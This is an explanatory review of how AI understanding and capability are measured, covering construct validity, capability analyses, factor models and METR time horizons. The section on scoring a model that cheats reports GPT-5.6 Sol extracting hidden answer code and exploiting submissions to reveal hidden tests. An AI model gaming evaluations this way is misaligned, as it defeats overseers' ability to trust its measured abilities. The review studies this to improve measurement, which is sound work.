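# Defining and measuring understanding, knowledge and capability in AI systems

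## How a disputed word becomes a measurement

Evaluators try to find out what AI systems can do and where they fail, which matters to a developer releasing a system or a hospital buying one. They often describe systems in words ordinarily used for people, saying that a system "knows" organic chemistry, "understands" a contract or has the "capability" to write software. None of these words has an agreed test, so two careful evaluators can accept the same results and still disagree about whether the word applies.

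Most of the disputes concern language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training enables it to answer questions and follow instructions, as ChatGPT does. Evaluators usually test models with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that they can compare one system with another. They run the benchmark through a harness, software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and sets how many attempts it gets. The same model can score differently with a different harness. Some researchers instead examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They use a probe, a small classifier trained to identify one piece of information from that activity, such as the grammatical subject of a sentence.

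### From a word to a verdict

Getting from a word like "understands" to a verdict like "this model passes" takes several decisions, which people easily confuse. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of nineteen practitioners who evaluate products that run on language models, uses separate terms for these decisions. A construct is the property that someone wants to assess. A measurement turns the construct into observable data, a metric turns the data into a number, and a criterion sets the number that counts as good enough. In the paper's example, accuracy is the construct. The F1 score, a standard number between 0 and 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses, is a metric for it, and the requirement that F1 exceed 0.95 is a criterion. Another term, the operational definition, belongs between the construct and the measurement. It is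 a rule for which observations count as the construct being present, and to what degree.

Suppose a school wants to know whether its ten-year-olds can read well enough for the next year's work. The construct is reading ability, which a teacher can't observe directly and must infer from what a child does after looking at a page. The school therefore adopts an operational definition that a child has reading ability to the degree that she can answer questions about an unfamiliar passage from the passage alone. For the measurement, every child gets three short passages, thirty questions and forty minutes, and a teacher marks the answers against a key. The metric is the percentage of correct answers, and the criterion is 70 per cent. Ana gets 24 questions right, or 80 per cent, so the school concludes that she reads well enough.

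The school could have decided otherwise at every step. It could have asked the children to read aloud and counted their mistakes, which would favour a child who pronounces every word well but understands none of the text. It could have set the criterion at 85 per cent, and Ana would have failed without any change in how she reads. van der Maden and colleagues point out that setting a threshold involves a value judgement about what performance is acceptable, which is separate from the choice of what to measure and how. They also recall earlier interviews in which developers of text-generating software, asked about their quality goals, gave a metric instead of a construct. They discussed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

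### A game in place of a question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game. He rejected defining "machine" and "think" by their normal use, because the answer would then have to come from something like a Gallup poll. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who puts questions to both and receives typewritten answers. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, while she tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before.

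Turing's question can be answered by counting wrong identifications. The measurement is a typed interrogation, the metric is the rate of wrong identifications, and the criterion is that rate in the original game between a man and a woman. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. This figure is a forecast of progress, though it is easy to misread as the pass mark.

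The game's relation to thinking is less clear. Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he granted that he could not completely abandon it, since people would disagree about whether the game was an appropriate substitute. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and asked whether a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He thought this objection very strong and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. The reply is fair, but if something can think and still lose the game, then success in the game is at most a sign of thinking, not what thinking consists in.

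Turing made a similar point in answering another critic, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner asking a sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as the summer's day in its poem. The machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. A device that only plays back a recorded sonnet could not respond to such questions, so the examiner learns more from the answers than from the poem.

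### A concept as its measuring procedure

Turing replaced one question with another but did not fully equate them. Operationalism, a doctrine already more than twenty years old, supplied a way to do so by equating a concept with the way it is measured. Bridgman (1927) held in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", the operations being those used to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) connects the doctrine with his laboratory work at Harvard, where he produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down. At each new record, he had to establish a new way of measuring before he could say what pressure he had reached. This helps explain why he distrusted concepts that came without a method of measurement.

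His main example was length. People measure a room with a ruler and the distance to the moon by the time light takes to go there and back. He argued that because these are different operations, they strictly define different concepts and should have different names. He accepted using the word "length" for both where both methods apply and agree within experimental error, but only as a practical convenience. He did not think this agreement showed that the two methods measured the same thing.

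For the school, the doctrine would mean that reading ability is whatever the thirty questions measure, and that the reading-aloud test measures a different property with the same name. This is attractive because nobody needs to argue about what reading "really" is, and anyone who doubts a result can repeat the procedure. Behaviourist psychologists, who wanted to rid their science of reports about private experience, adopted the doctrine enthusiastically. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger in terms of the time since the last feeding, although he did not deny that hunger was also a feeling.

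The objections collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy have since persuaded most philosophers and psychologists. Donald Gillies observed that if the procedure defines the concept, the procedure is valid by convention, and there is no point in asking whether it is valid. A parent who complained that Ana's test had little to do with reading would be talking nonsense. Carl Hempel objected that every method would create a new concept, while science aims at a simple and unified account. Each AI benchmark would then have its own concept of understanding, and there would be no reason to suppose that any two of them concerned the same thing. Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, a natural ally of the doctrine, wrote in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28* that the identity of concept and operations "cannot be taken literally", and Bridgman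 himself conceded in 1938 that his formula went too far when taken out of context.

A more modest practice survived. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that when scientists give an operational definition, they partially and provisionally specify how they use a term by naming the observations they will treat as signs of what it refers to. They can revise the definition if it works poorly.

### One fallible sign among several

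Psychologists needed a replacement for strict operationalism because they still tested for anxiety and intelligence, which they could not observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) supplied one in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers claim it measures. They argue that a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the tissues will not accept hours since feeding as equivalent to hunger, because hours since feeding don't reflect how much energy the animal has spent.

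Their best illustration is temperature. People first noticed that some objects feel hotter than others. They then found that a column of mercury expands roughly in step with that feeling, and that observers agree more about the column's height than about how hot something feels. Using the column, they also found more regular laws, such as that samples of one material melt at nearly the same reading. Later, physicists explained why mercury expands with heat using a theory of moving particles. Touch, which people had first used to judge the thermometer, turned out to be the worse measure. If a concept were just its measuring procedure, the thermometer could not have been a better measure of the same thing.

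When there is no perfect measure to check a test against, the pattern of its correlations with other measures can support the claim that it measures its construct. Cronbach and Meehl invent a test X whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing that he has failed an exam (a correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one). That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but not to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might equally measure academic ambition. Scores on X also correlate at 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of how tense the person is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or vocational aims, although one would expect them to if X measured ambition. Together, these results support the claim that X measures anxiety. Interpreting them depends on what Cronbach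 and Meehl call a nomological network, the set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe.

Validity comes in degrees, and investigators can often only bound it. Suppose a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. The square of the correlation gives the proportion of variation the two tests share, so at least 16 per cent of the variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that does require creativity, then tentatively at least 36 per cent of the variation does reflect it. The true proportion that reflects creativity would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent. A test can also support one conclusion but not another, which is why Cronbach and Meehl write that "One does not validate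 a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

The users of a test must agree on what a construct means before evidence can settle whether the test measures it. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, the second can conclude from the same data that a test measures aggressiveness while the first concludes that it does not. Much of the disagreement over whether AI systems "understand" similarly arises because people mean different things by the word.

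Forty years later, the psychologist Messick generalized this position in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He argued that a score is one of an open-ended set of indicators of a construct, and neither equals nor defines it. He distinguished two ways an indicator can go wrong. A test may leave out part of the construct, as Ana's would if all three passages were stories and she could not follow written instructions. Or something irrelevant may affect the scores. Ana will score too high if she already knows one of the passages well, and weak readers will score too low on a history exam written in needlessly difficult prose. Reading skill is irrelevant to the history exam but is what Ana's test is meant to measure, so nobody can tell what is irrelevant without first deciding what the construct includes, which Messick admitted is often contentious.

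Psychologists have not always put the theory into practice. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers carry out the validation that the 1955 article recommends, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that AI researchers have adopted the same theory and also neglect to apply it.

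### Constitution and evidence

People who evaluate AI systems often leave open whether a good score constitutes the property being measured or is only evidence for it. The theory of construct validity answers this question for psychological traits. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, illustrates the difference with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the time in a table of past observations and returns the recorded distance. EQUATION computes the distance from Newtonian physics, as *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. Because the formula ignores air friction, it can be less accurate than the table for the times the table contains. On one assessment, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right and EQUATION 76 per cent.

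Two scientists, whom the paper calls Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, agree on every fact about LOOK-UP and EQUATION but disagree about which system has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because he takes performance to be at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP stores a list. She treats the score as indirect evidence, which her knowledge of a system's internals can outweigh.

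A better test would narrow the disagreement. If the assessment included times that are missing from the table, LOOK-UP would presumably do badly, and Dr Benchmark could change his mind without giving up his principle. He might add that he meant success over the whole range of questions about falling objects, of which any one assessment is only a sample. That position is sensible, and it is not operationalism, since a sample can mislead. But Chen and colleagues note that under some conditions the two systems perform exactly alike and still differ inside. In those cases the disagreement remains, and it depends on what one takes understanding to be. Philosophers and psychologists have offered rival accounts of that.

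### Naming the system

A claim about understanding must also specify which systems it covers. Turing saw that his question would stay vague until he defined "machine", so he allowed only digital computers in the imitation game. He added that he was asking whether some imaginable computer would do well in it, not whether the computers of 1950 would. A poor performance by one of those computers would therefore not have shown that the answer was no.

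Chen and colleagues put such claims in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is the system and T is the thing understood. They distinguish four levels at which an evaluator can specify S. A base system is a general technique, as in "Do language models understand language?" A trained system is a single model whose training is complete and whose contents are frozen. An embedded system is a trained model with access to outside resources while it works, such as the internet or a person's step-by-step instructions. A distributed system is the model and those resources treated as one unit, so the understanding need not be in any one part. The last two can involve the same model and resources. Similarly, if Ana reads a hard text while her brother explains the long words, one can ask whether Ana understands it with his help or whether the two of them understand it together.

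Confusion about the level causes practical problems. The practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed mostly evaluate whole products, made up of a model, its prompts, a search component and a user interface. They often collected sound results but could not use them to improve the product, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompts, the search or the model. Outsiders may know even less, since many products presented as one model pass each query to one of several models. Where a company keeps the design private, Chen and colleagues suggest, researchers may have to attach the claim to whatever level they can examine. They also advise evaluators to narrow S and T until both match the evidence. A score that a model earned with a search engine does not support a claim about that model alone, and one model's failure on English syntax does not support the claim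 that language models do not understand language.

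## What it means for a model to have a capability

The most common claim about an AI system is that it can do something, such as add numbers, pass a bar exam or write a convincing phishing email. This claim goes beyond any test result, because a result records what the model did on one occasion, while a capability includes what it could do in situations that never arise. Linguists and psychologists make a similar distinction between performance, the behaviour they observe, and competence, the underlying ability that behaviour may not fully reflect.

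In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A single judgement doesn't settle the question, because he might get it right by guessing or wrong because the room is too dark. Even a long run of correct judgements may not settle it. Kevin might have seen these vases before and memorised which were forgeries, or he might be picking out the shabbier vases, which in this batch happen to be the forged ones. Either way, he could fail on a new batch.

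Harding and Sharadin think most people who build and test models assume, usually without saying so, that a model can do X if there are some conditions under which it reliably does X. They call this the orthodox analysis. It gives the right result for Kevin in the dark room, since he only needs some lighting in which he does well, but it fails when a model's answers are right by coincidence. Suppose a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model prints 57. The sum is right, but it is no evidence that the model can add. An evaluator could write a prompt like this, with the right answer inserted, for every pair of numbers. The model would then get every sum right, so on the orthodox analysis it could add.

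### Success when the model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin address this problem by counting only the occasions when the model is "trying". On their conditional analysis, a model can do X if, under some conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of that output. By "trying" they mean only that aiming at X best explains the output, and they do not claim that a model has a will or intentions.

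The idea has a long history in the philosophy of ability. Early in the twentieth century, G. E. Moore and others proposed that a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she chose or tried to. This explains how people can have abilities they aren't using. A swimmer lying on the beach can swim because she would swim if she tried. Philosophers also distinguish a general ability, such as being able to hit a home run, from being able to hit one off the next pitch. Harding and Sharadin mainly want to define the general kind.

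A good explanation predicts what would have happened if things had been different, so they test for trying by changing the input. If a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" An output that passes both checks counts as an attempt at addition, even if it is wrong. A model told to print 57 for every question fails the first check, because it still prints 57 when the right answer is 58. A model that prints 57 when asked for a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, because rewording the request would probably produce another number.

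The word "reliably" applies to queries, the individual problems the model faces, such as pairs of numbers to add, and not to the test conditions, which include the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing each next word. Harding and Sharadin take the model to be the bare trained network, meaning its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model must therefore succeed on many sums, but one way of asking that lets it do so is enough. How often it must succeed depends on the capability, and a single success may matter if the worry is hate speech.

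In their procedure, an evaluator collects outputs under several sets of conditions and discards any outputs that fail the test of whether the model was trying. The model counts as having the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions.

### Rare prompts, fine-tuning and luck

Suppose an evaluator tries a thousand prompts and only one gets a model to solve chemistry problems. Whether the model has the capability depends on how that prompt works. If the model usually solves whatever chemistry problem the evaluator inserts into the prompt, it has the capability. The other 999 prompts show only that elicitation, the effort to bring out a system's best performance, is difficult in this case. If the prompt led to one correct answer and does not help with other problems, the model lacks the capability. If the prompt works because it contains the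 answers, the model is copying, so its outputs are not attempts at chemistry. This test does not measure how often the model will help an ordinary user with her homework. Harding and Sharadin suggest reporting separately how often a model tries.

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters, so fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, produces a new model that may be able to do things the old one could not. They allow that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability, and suggest that the amount of computation required could measure how hard the ability was to elicit. But they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from its parameters, which implies that there is no sharp line between bringing out an ability and teaching one.

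Fine-tuning can also hide an ability. Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between outputs, which makes the models much less likely to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly leaves the ability intact but makes the model try less often. It makes few changes to the parameters compared with earlier training, further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and users can get round it with suitable prompts.

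To separate capability from luck, they imagine a program called UNIFORM that picks each piece of text at random, whatever the input. UNIFORM could produce any answer that a language model gives, so it could pass the bar exam by chance. But its outputs are just as likely to change when an evaluator rewords a question as when she asks a different one. They are therefore not attempts to answer the question, and passing by chance would not show that UNIFORM has the capability to pass the exam.

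Memorised answers are a more common problem. Other researchers found that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, had largely memorised the cause-and-effect problems they were using to study its causal reasoning. If a model succeeds only through memory, it should do worse on new problems of the same kind. Harding and Sharadin add that such a model may still have a narrower ability, just as an auctioneer could usefully employ Kevin if every vase that came in was one he had seen before.

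### Objections to the conditional analysis

Suppose developers trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. Most people would say they had removed the ability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and the analysis then implies that it still has the ability. A related problem arises for people, since someone may dance well when she isn't thinking about it but flail as soon as she tries.

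Harding and Sharadin amend the original analysis with an idea from the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues. On this account, a person can do X if some action is practically available to her and she would typically do X if she tried to do that action. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that amounts to it. This gives the intuitive answer about the perfectly trained model. It also makes the ability depend on the probabilities of certain outputs, which were a separate matter in the original analysis.

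The test for trying can also exclude genuine failures. Suppose a model is given 100 sums. It gets 60 right however the evaluator words the question, but on the other 40 its answers are wrong and vary with the wording. The evaluator discards those 40 because they fail the test, which leaves a record of 60 out of 60, and a model that adds badly counts as adding reliably. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence is weaker when the model tries on few queries, but that warning doesn't resolve this case, because 60 sums is a fairly large number.

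The problem affects their test more than their definition. They present the test as only one way to find out whether a model is trying, and say that evaluators may need to look at its internal activity, which might show whether the model made a mistake while adding or was doing something else. They acknowledge that no behavioural test can separate two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, and give genuine understanding of meaning as a plausible example. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the wording changes the problem, so the evaluator has no irrelevant change to make.

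### A hidden variable behind many scores

The conditional analysis gives a yes-or-no answer once someone has set a standard of reliability. Evaluators often want to know how much of a capability a model has, and one approach is to infer this from scores on many tests. This approach extends Cronbach and Meehl's use of correlations. For example, scores on several mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on history benchmarks. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), compares the statistical models that researchers use to make this inference.

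Social scientists use latent factor models, which they developed to study human abilities. The basic equation is

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of one model's benchmark scores, and *f* is a shorter list of its hidden abilities, or factors. *L* is a table of how strongly each score depends on each ability, and *e* is error specific to a benchmark, such as the effect of a confusing instruction. Researchers observe only *x*, for many models, and estimate the rest from correlations among the scores.

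This method tends to find one large factor behind language models' performance on nearly every test. Kearns describes a study by Ilić and Gignac in which a single factor, which they named Artificial General Ability, accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation in the scores of 591 models. Kearns suspects that such factors mostly reflect the number of parameters a model has. People have no counterpart to this number, so the method makes no allowance for it. The evidence for Kearns's suspicion is mixed. In an earlier study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, but size explained only a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's factor.

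Computer scientists instead use scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size, measured by its number of parameters or the computation used to train it. When these laws predict a benchmark score, the curve is usually S-shaped, since no score can be below 0 or above 1. Ruan and colleagues replaced size with capabilities in these laws. They took benchmark scores for 77 models and calculated the weighted sums of scores that best captured the differences between models. Three such sums accounted for 96.7 per cent of the variation, and the first alone for about 80 per cent. They then used these sums to predict performance on more complex tasks. The method does not account for error, so the quirks of a particular benchmark affect the estimate of capability.

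Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. Size influences each hidden ability, as in a scaling law, and the abilities influence the scores with some error, as in a latent factor model. Kearns also transforms the scores to correct for guessing on multiple-choice questions and allow for the S-shaped curve.

Kearns used data on 4,395 models and 19 tasks from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for openly available models. The tasks included detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In an ordinary latent factor model, one factor explained 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent. According to Kearns, the structured model removed a dominant factor that was a proxy for model size.

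But transforming the scores, rather than adding model size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. When Kearns transformed the scores and left size out of the analysis, the three largest factors explained 41, 37 and 14 per cent of the variance, almost exactly as when size was included. The main factors in the structured model also still correlate with size. Adding size improved two standard statistics that reward a good fit and penalise complexity, but slightly worsened the plain measures of fit.

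Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities predict performance on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, related them to scores on the remaining task using the lowest-scoring 80 per cent of models, and predicted the other models' scores. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.561 for size alone. Capabilities inferred from other tasks thus predicted performance much better than size did. The structured model's advantage over Ruan and colleagues' method was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70 per cent of it came from one task, on reasoning about sequences of events.

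The number of models probably exaggerates the amount of evidence, too. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from the leaderboard and removed most of them, partly because many were redundant. Kearns kept every model with complete results.

### Capability in hours of human work

A factor score has no natural unit, which makes it hard to explain to anyone deciding whether to use a model. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses a familiar unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The paper reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

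METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results. One can write the curve as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *P* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon. The number *β* sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*, a shape that psychologists also use to relate a person's ability to the difficulty of a test question.

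Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An 80 per cent chance means odds of four to one, so (289/27)^*β* must equal 4, which makes *β* about 0.585. For an eight-hour task, *t* is 480 minutes and (480/289)^0.585 is about 1.35, so the probability of success is 1/(1 + 1.35), or about 0.43.

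With this value of *β*, the odds of success fall by only a third each time the length of the task doubles. If the same rate held for very short tasks, Opus 4.5 would have a 99 per cent horizon of about seven seconds. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, though people easily misread it as how long an AI system can work by itself. When a system can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR's tasks come mainly from three technical fields, have clear criteria for success and require no knowledge of an existing project, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a day's work in any job. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire, who would take longer than someone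 familiar with the work.

The 50 per cent figure also averages over a lot of variation between tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the average mixes tasks that GPT-5 can do reliably with tasks it apparently cannot do at all.

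To estimate a horizon well, METR needs both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails, and it began to run short of hard ones. In January 2026 it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The next month it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little basis for an upper limit. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post, argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model needs to solve only one more task to appear to continue the exponential trend.

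### Scoring a model that cheats

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such runs.

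| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The largest is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The lowest figure comes from METR's usual method, but METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Different instructions might therefore have produced a different horizon for the same model. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond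 the best existing models.

Better data would narrow the intervals, but the three treatments would still measure different properties. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task by permitted means. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means, which is also a capability and may worry a security team. Discarding the runs with cheating comes closest to the conditional analysis, since a model that extracts the answer is not trying to solve the problem. The weakness in Harding and Sharadin's test matters in practice here, because if a model cheats mainly on tasks it could not otherwise complete, discarding those runs removes likely failures and makes the model look more capable than it is.

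METR has since changed the tasks it uses. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen to show whether the model could speed up AI research, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse when a task required judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Such tasks are closer to real research than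 fixing a program that must pass a set of tests, but METR cannot score them automatically and has to rely on its own researchers' opinions.

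## When a test score misstates what a model can do

GPT-5.6 Sol could pass some of METR's tasks without doing them, so counting those passes would have overstated its abilities. A score can also understate an ability when something about the test prevents a system from showing it. Linguists describe such cases with the distinction between competence and performance, which *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) traces to Noam Chomsky's 1965 work. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". She also understands relative clauses, but may get lost in "the cat that the dog that Ross fed bit ran away" because she can't keep so many unfinished clauses in memory. If she can't follow a sentence of Mandarin because she doesn't know the language, a better memory would not help.

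### Fair comparisons

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that people who compare humans with machines have neglected the distinction between performance and competence, while people who compare adults with infants or apes rely on it. Babies drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall. But they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to know about gravity and to drop toys because their motor control is poor. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which confirmed that chimpanzees lack more than the ability to speak.

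Firestone applies the same method to programs that classify images. An alteration too slight for people to notice can change a program's answer about what a photograph shows. The program receives every pixel, while a human eye blurs the image before the brain processes it, so the changed answer may not mean that machines see quite differently from people. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several programs and searched for alterations that would still make them call a cat a dog. The alterations that worked made the cat look doglike to people too, and people called it a dog when they saw it only briefly.

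Researchers can also impose a machine's limits on people. One program, AlexNet, confidently labels a certain meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". It has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot answer "some bars on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such a list, they agreed with the machine more often than chance. Other comparisons need separate versions of the task for people and programs. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses once the piece shrinks past a critical size. Programs' accuracy had seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had selected the pieces by testing people. When the pieces were selected by testing the program, its accuracy collapsed as well.

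Some differences remain after this treatment. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-classifying networks on abstract puzzles. The networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone found no unfair constraint that could explain the failure and concluded that the difference was deep. That conclusion may have been too quick. Kim and colleagues had attributed the failure to the networks' one-way design, in which later stages of processing send nothing back to earlier ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) concluded from a case study of visual reasoning tasks, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, that such feedback might not be necessary.

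### Knowing a language and using it

An evaluator of language competence must also decide which kind to measure. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities. It includes knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, for example to reason about a topic, make a request or flatter someone. It depends on memory, perception and social skill, none of which is specific to language.

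Mahowald and colleagues use evidence from the human brain to separate formal competence, which is command of a language's rules, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language and includes reasoning. The brain areas that respond when people read sentences do not respond when they do arithmetic or follow a logical argument. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and solve sums. Mahowald and colleagues therefore warn against inferring that a system that writes fluently must think well, or that one that reasons badly must have a poor command of language. In 2024 they judged that models had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Their judgement of functional competence is now dated, given the long programming tasks that models complete. A division in the human brain also doesn't prove that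 a language model is divided in the same way. But when a model gives a wrong answer about a sentence, evaluators can use the distinction to check whether it misread the grammar or reasoned badly about what it read.

### Scores that are too low

Psychologists who study children use the term "task demand" for a challenge that a test imposes but that is unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a baby having to use its clumsy hands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) looked for such demands in tests of language models. Reducing task demands does not necessarily make a test easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but they are part of what it is meant to measure. Putting the sums into stories about shopping adds a task demand, because the test then also requires reading.

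In one comparison, Hu and Frank had models either write an answer or, in effect, choose between given answers. A typical question says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first. Suppose a model gives "$1.50" a probability of 3 per cent and "$3" a probability of 2 per cent, with the rest spread over other continuations. The model will rarely produce the right answer when it writes freely, but it succeeds if the researcher compares only those two probabilities. Across analogies, trick questions like this one, word prediction and grammar, models did worse under the more demanding method, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. A demanding test therefore exaggerates how much ability a model gains as it grows, because part of the improvement in its score comes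 from coping better with the test.

The less demanding method has its own risks because the researcher has to supply the wrong answers, and an obviously silly one makes the choice too easy. Hu and Frank cite a study by West and colleagues in which models did better when they wrote answers than when they chose between them, possibly because the wrong answers were designed to be tempting.

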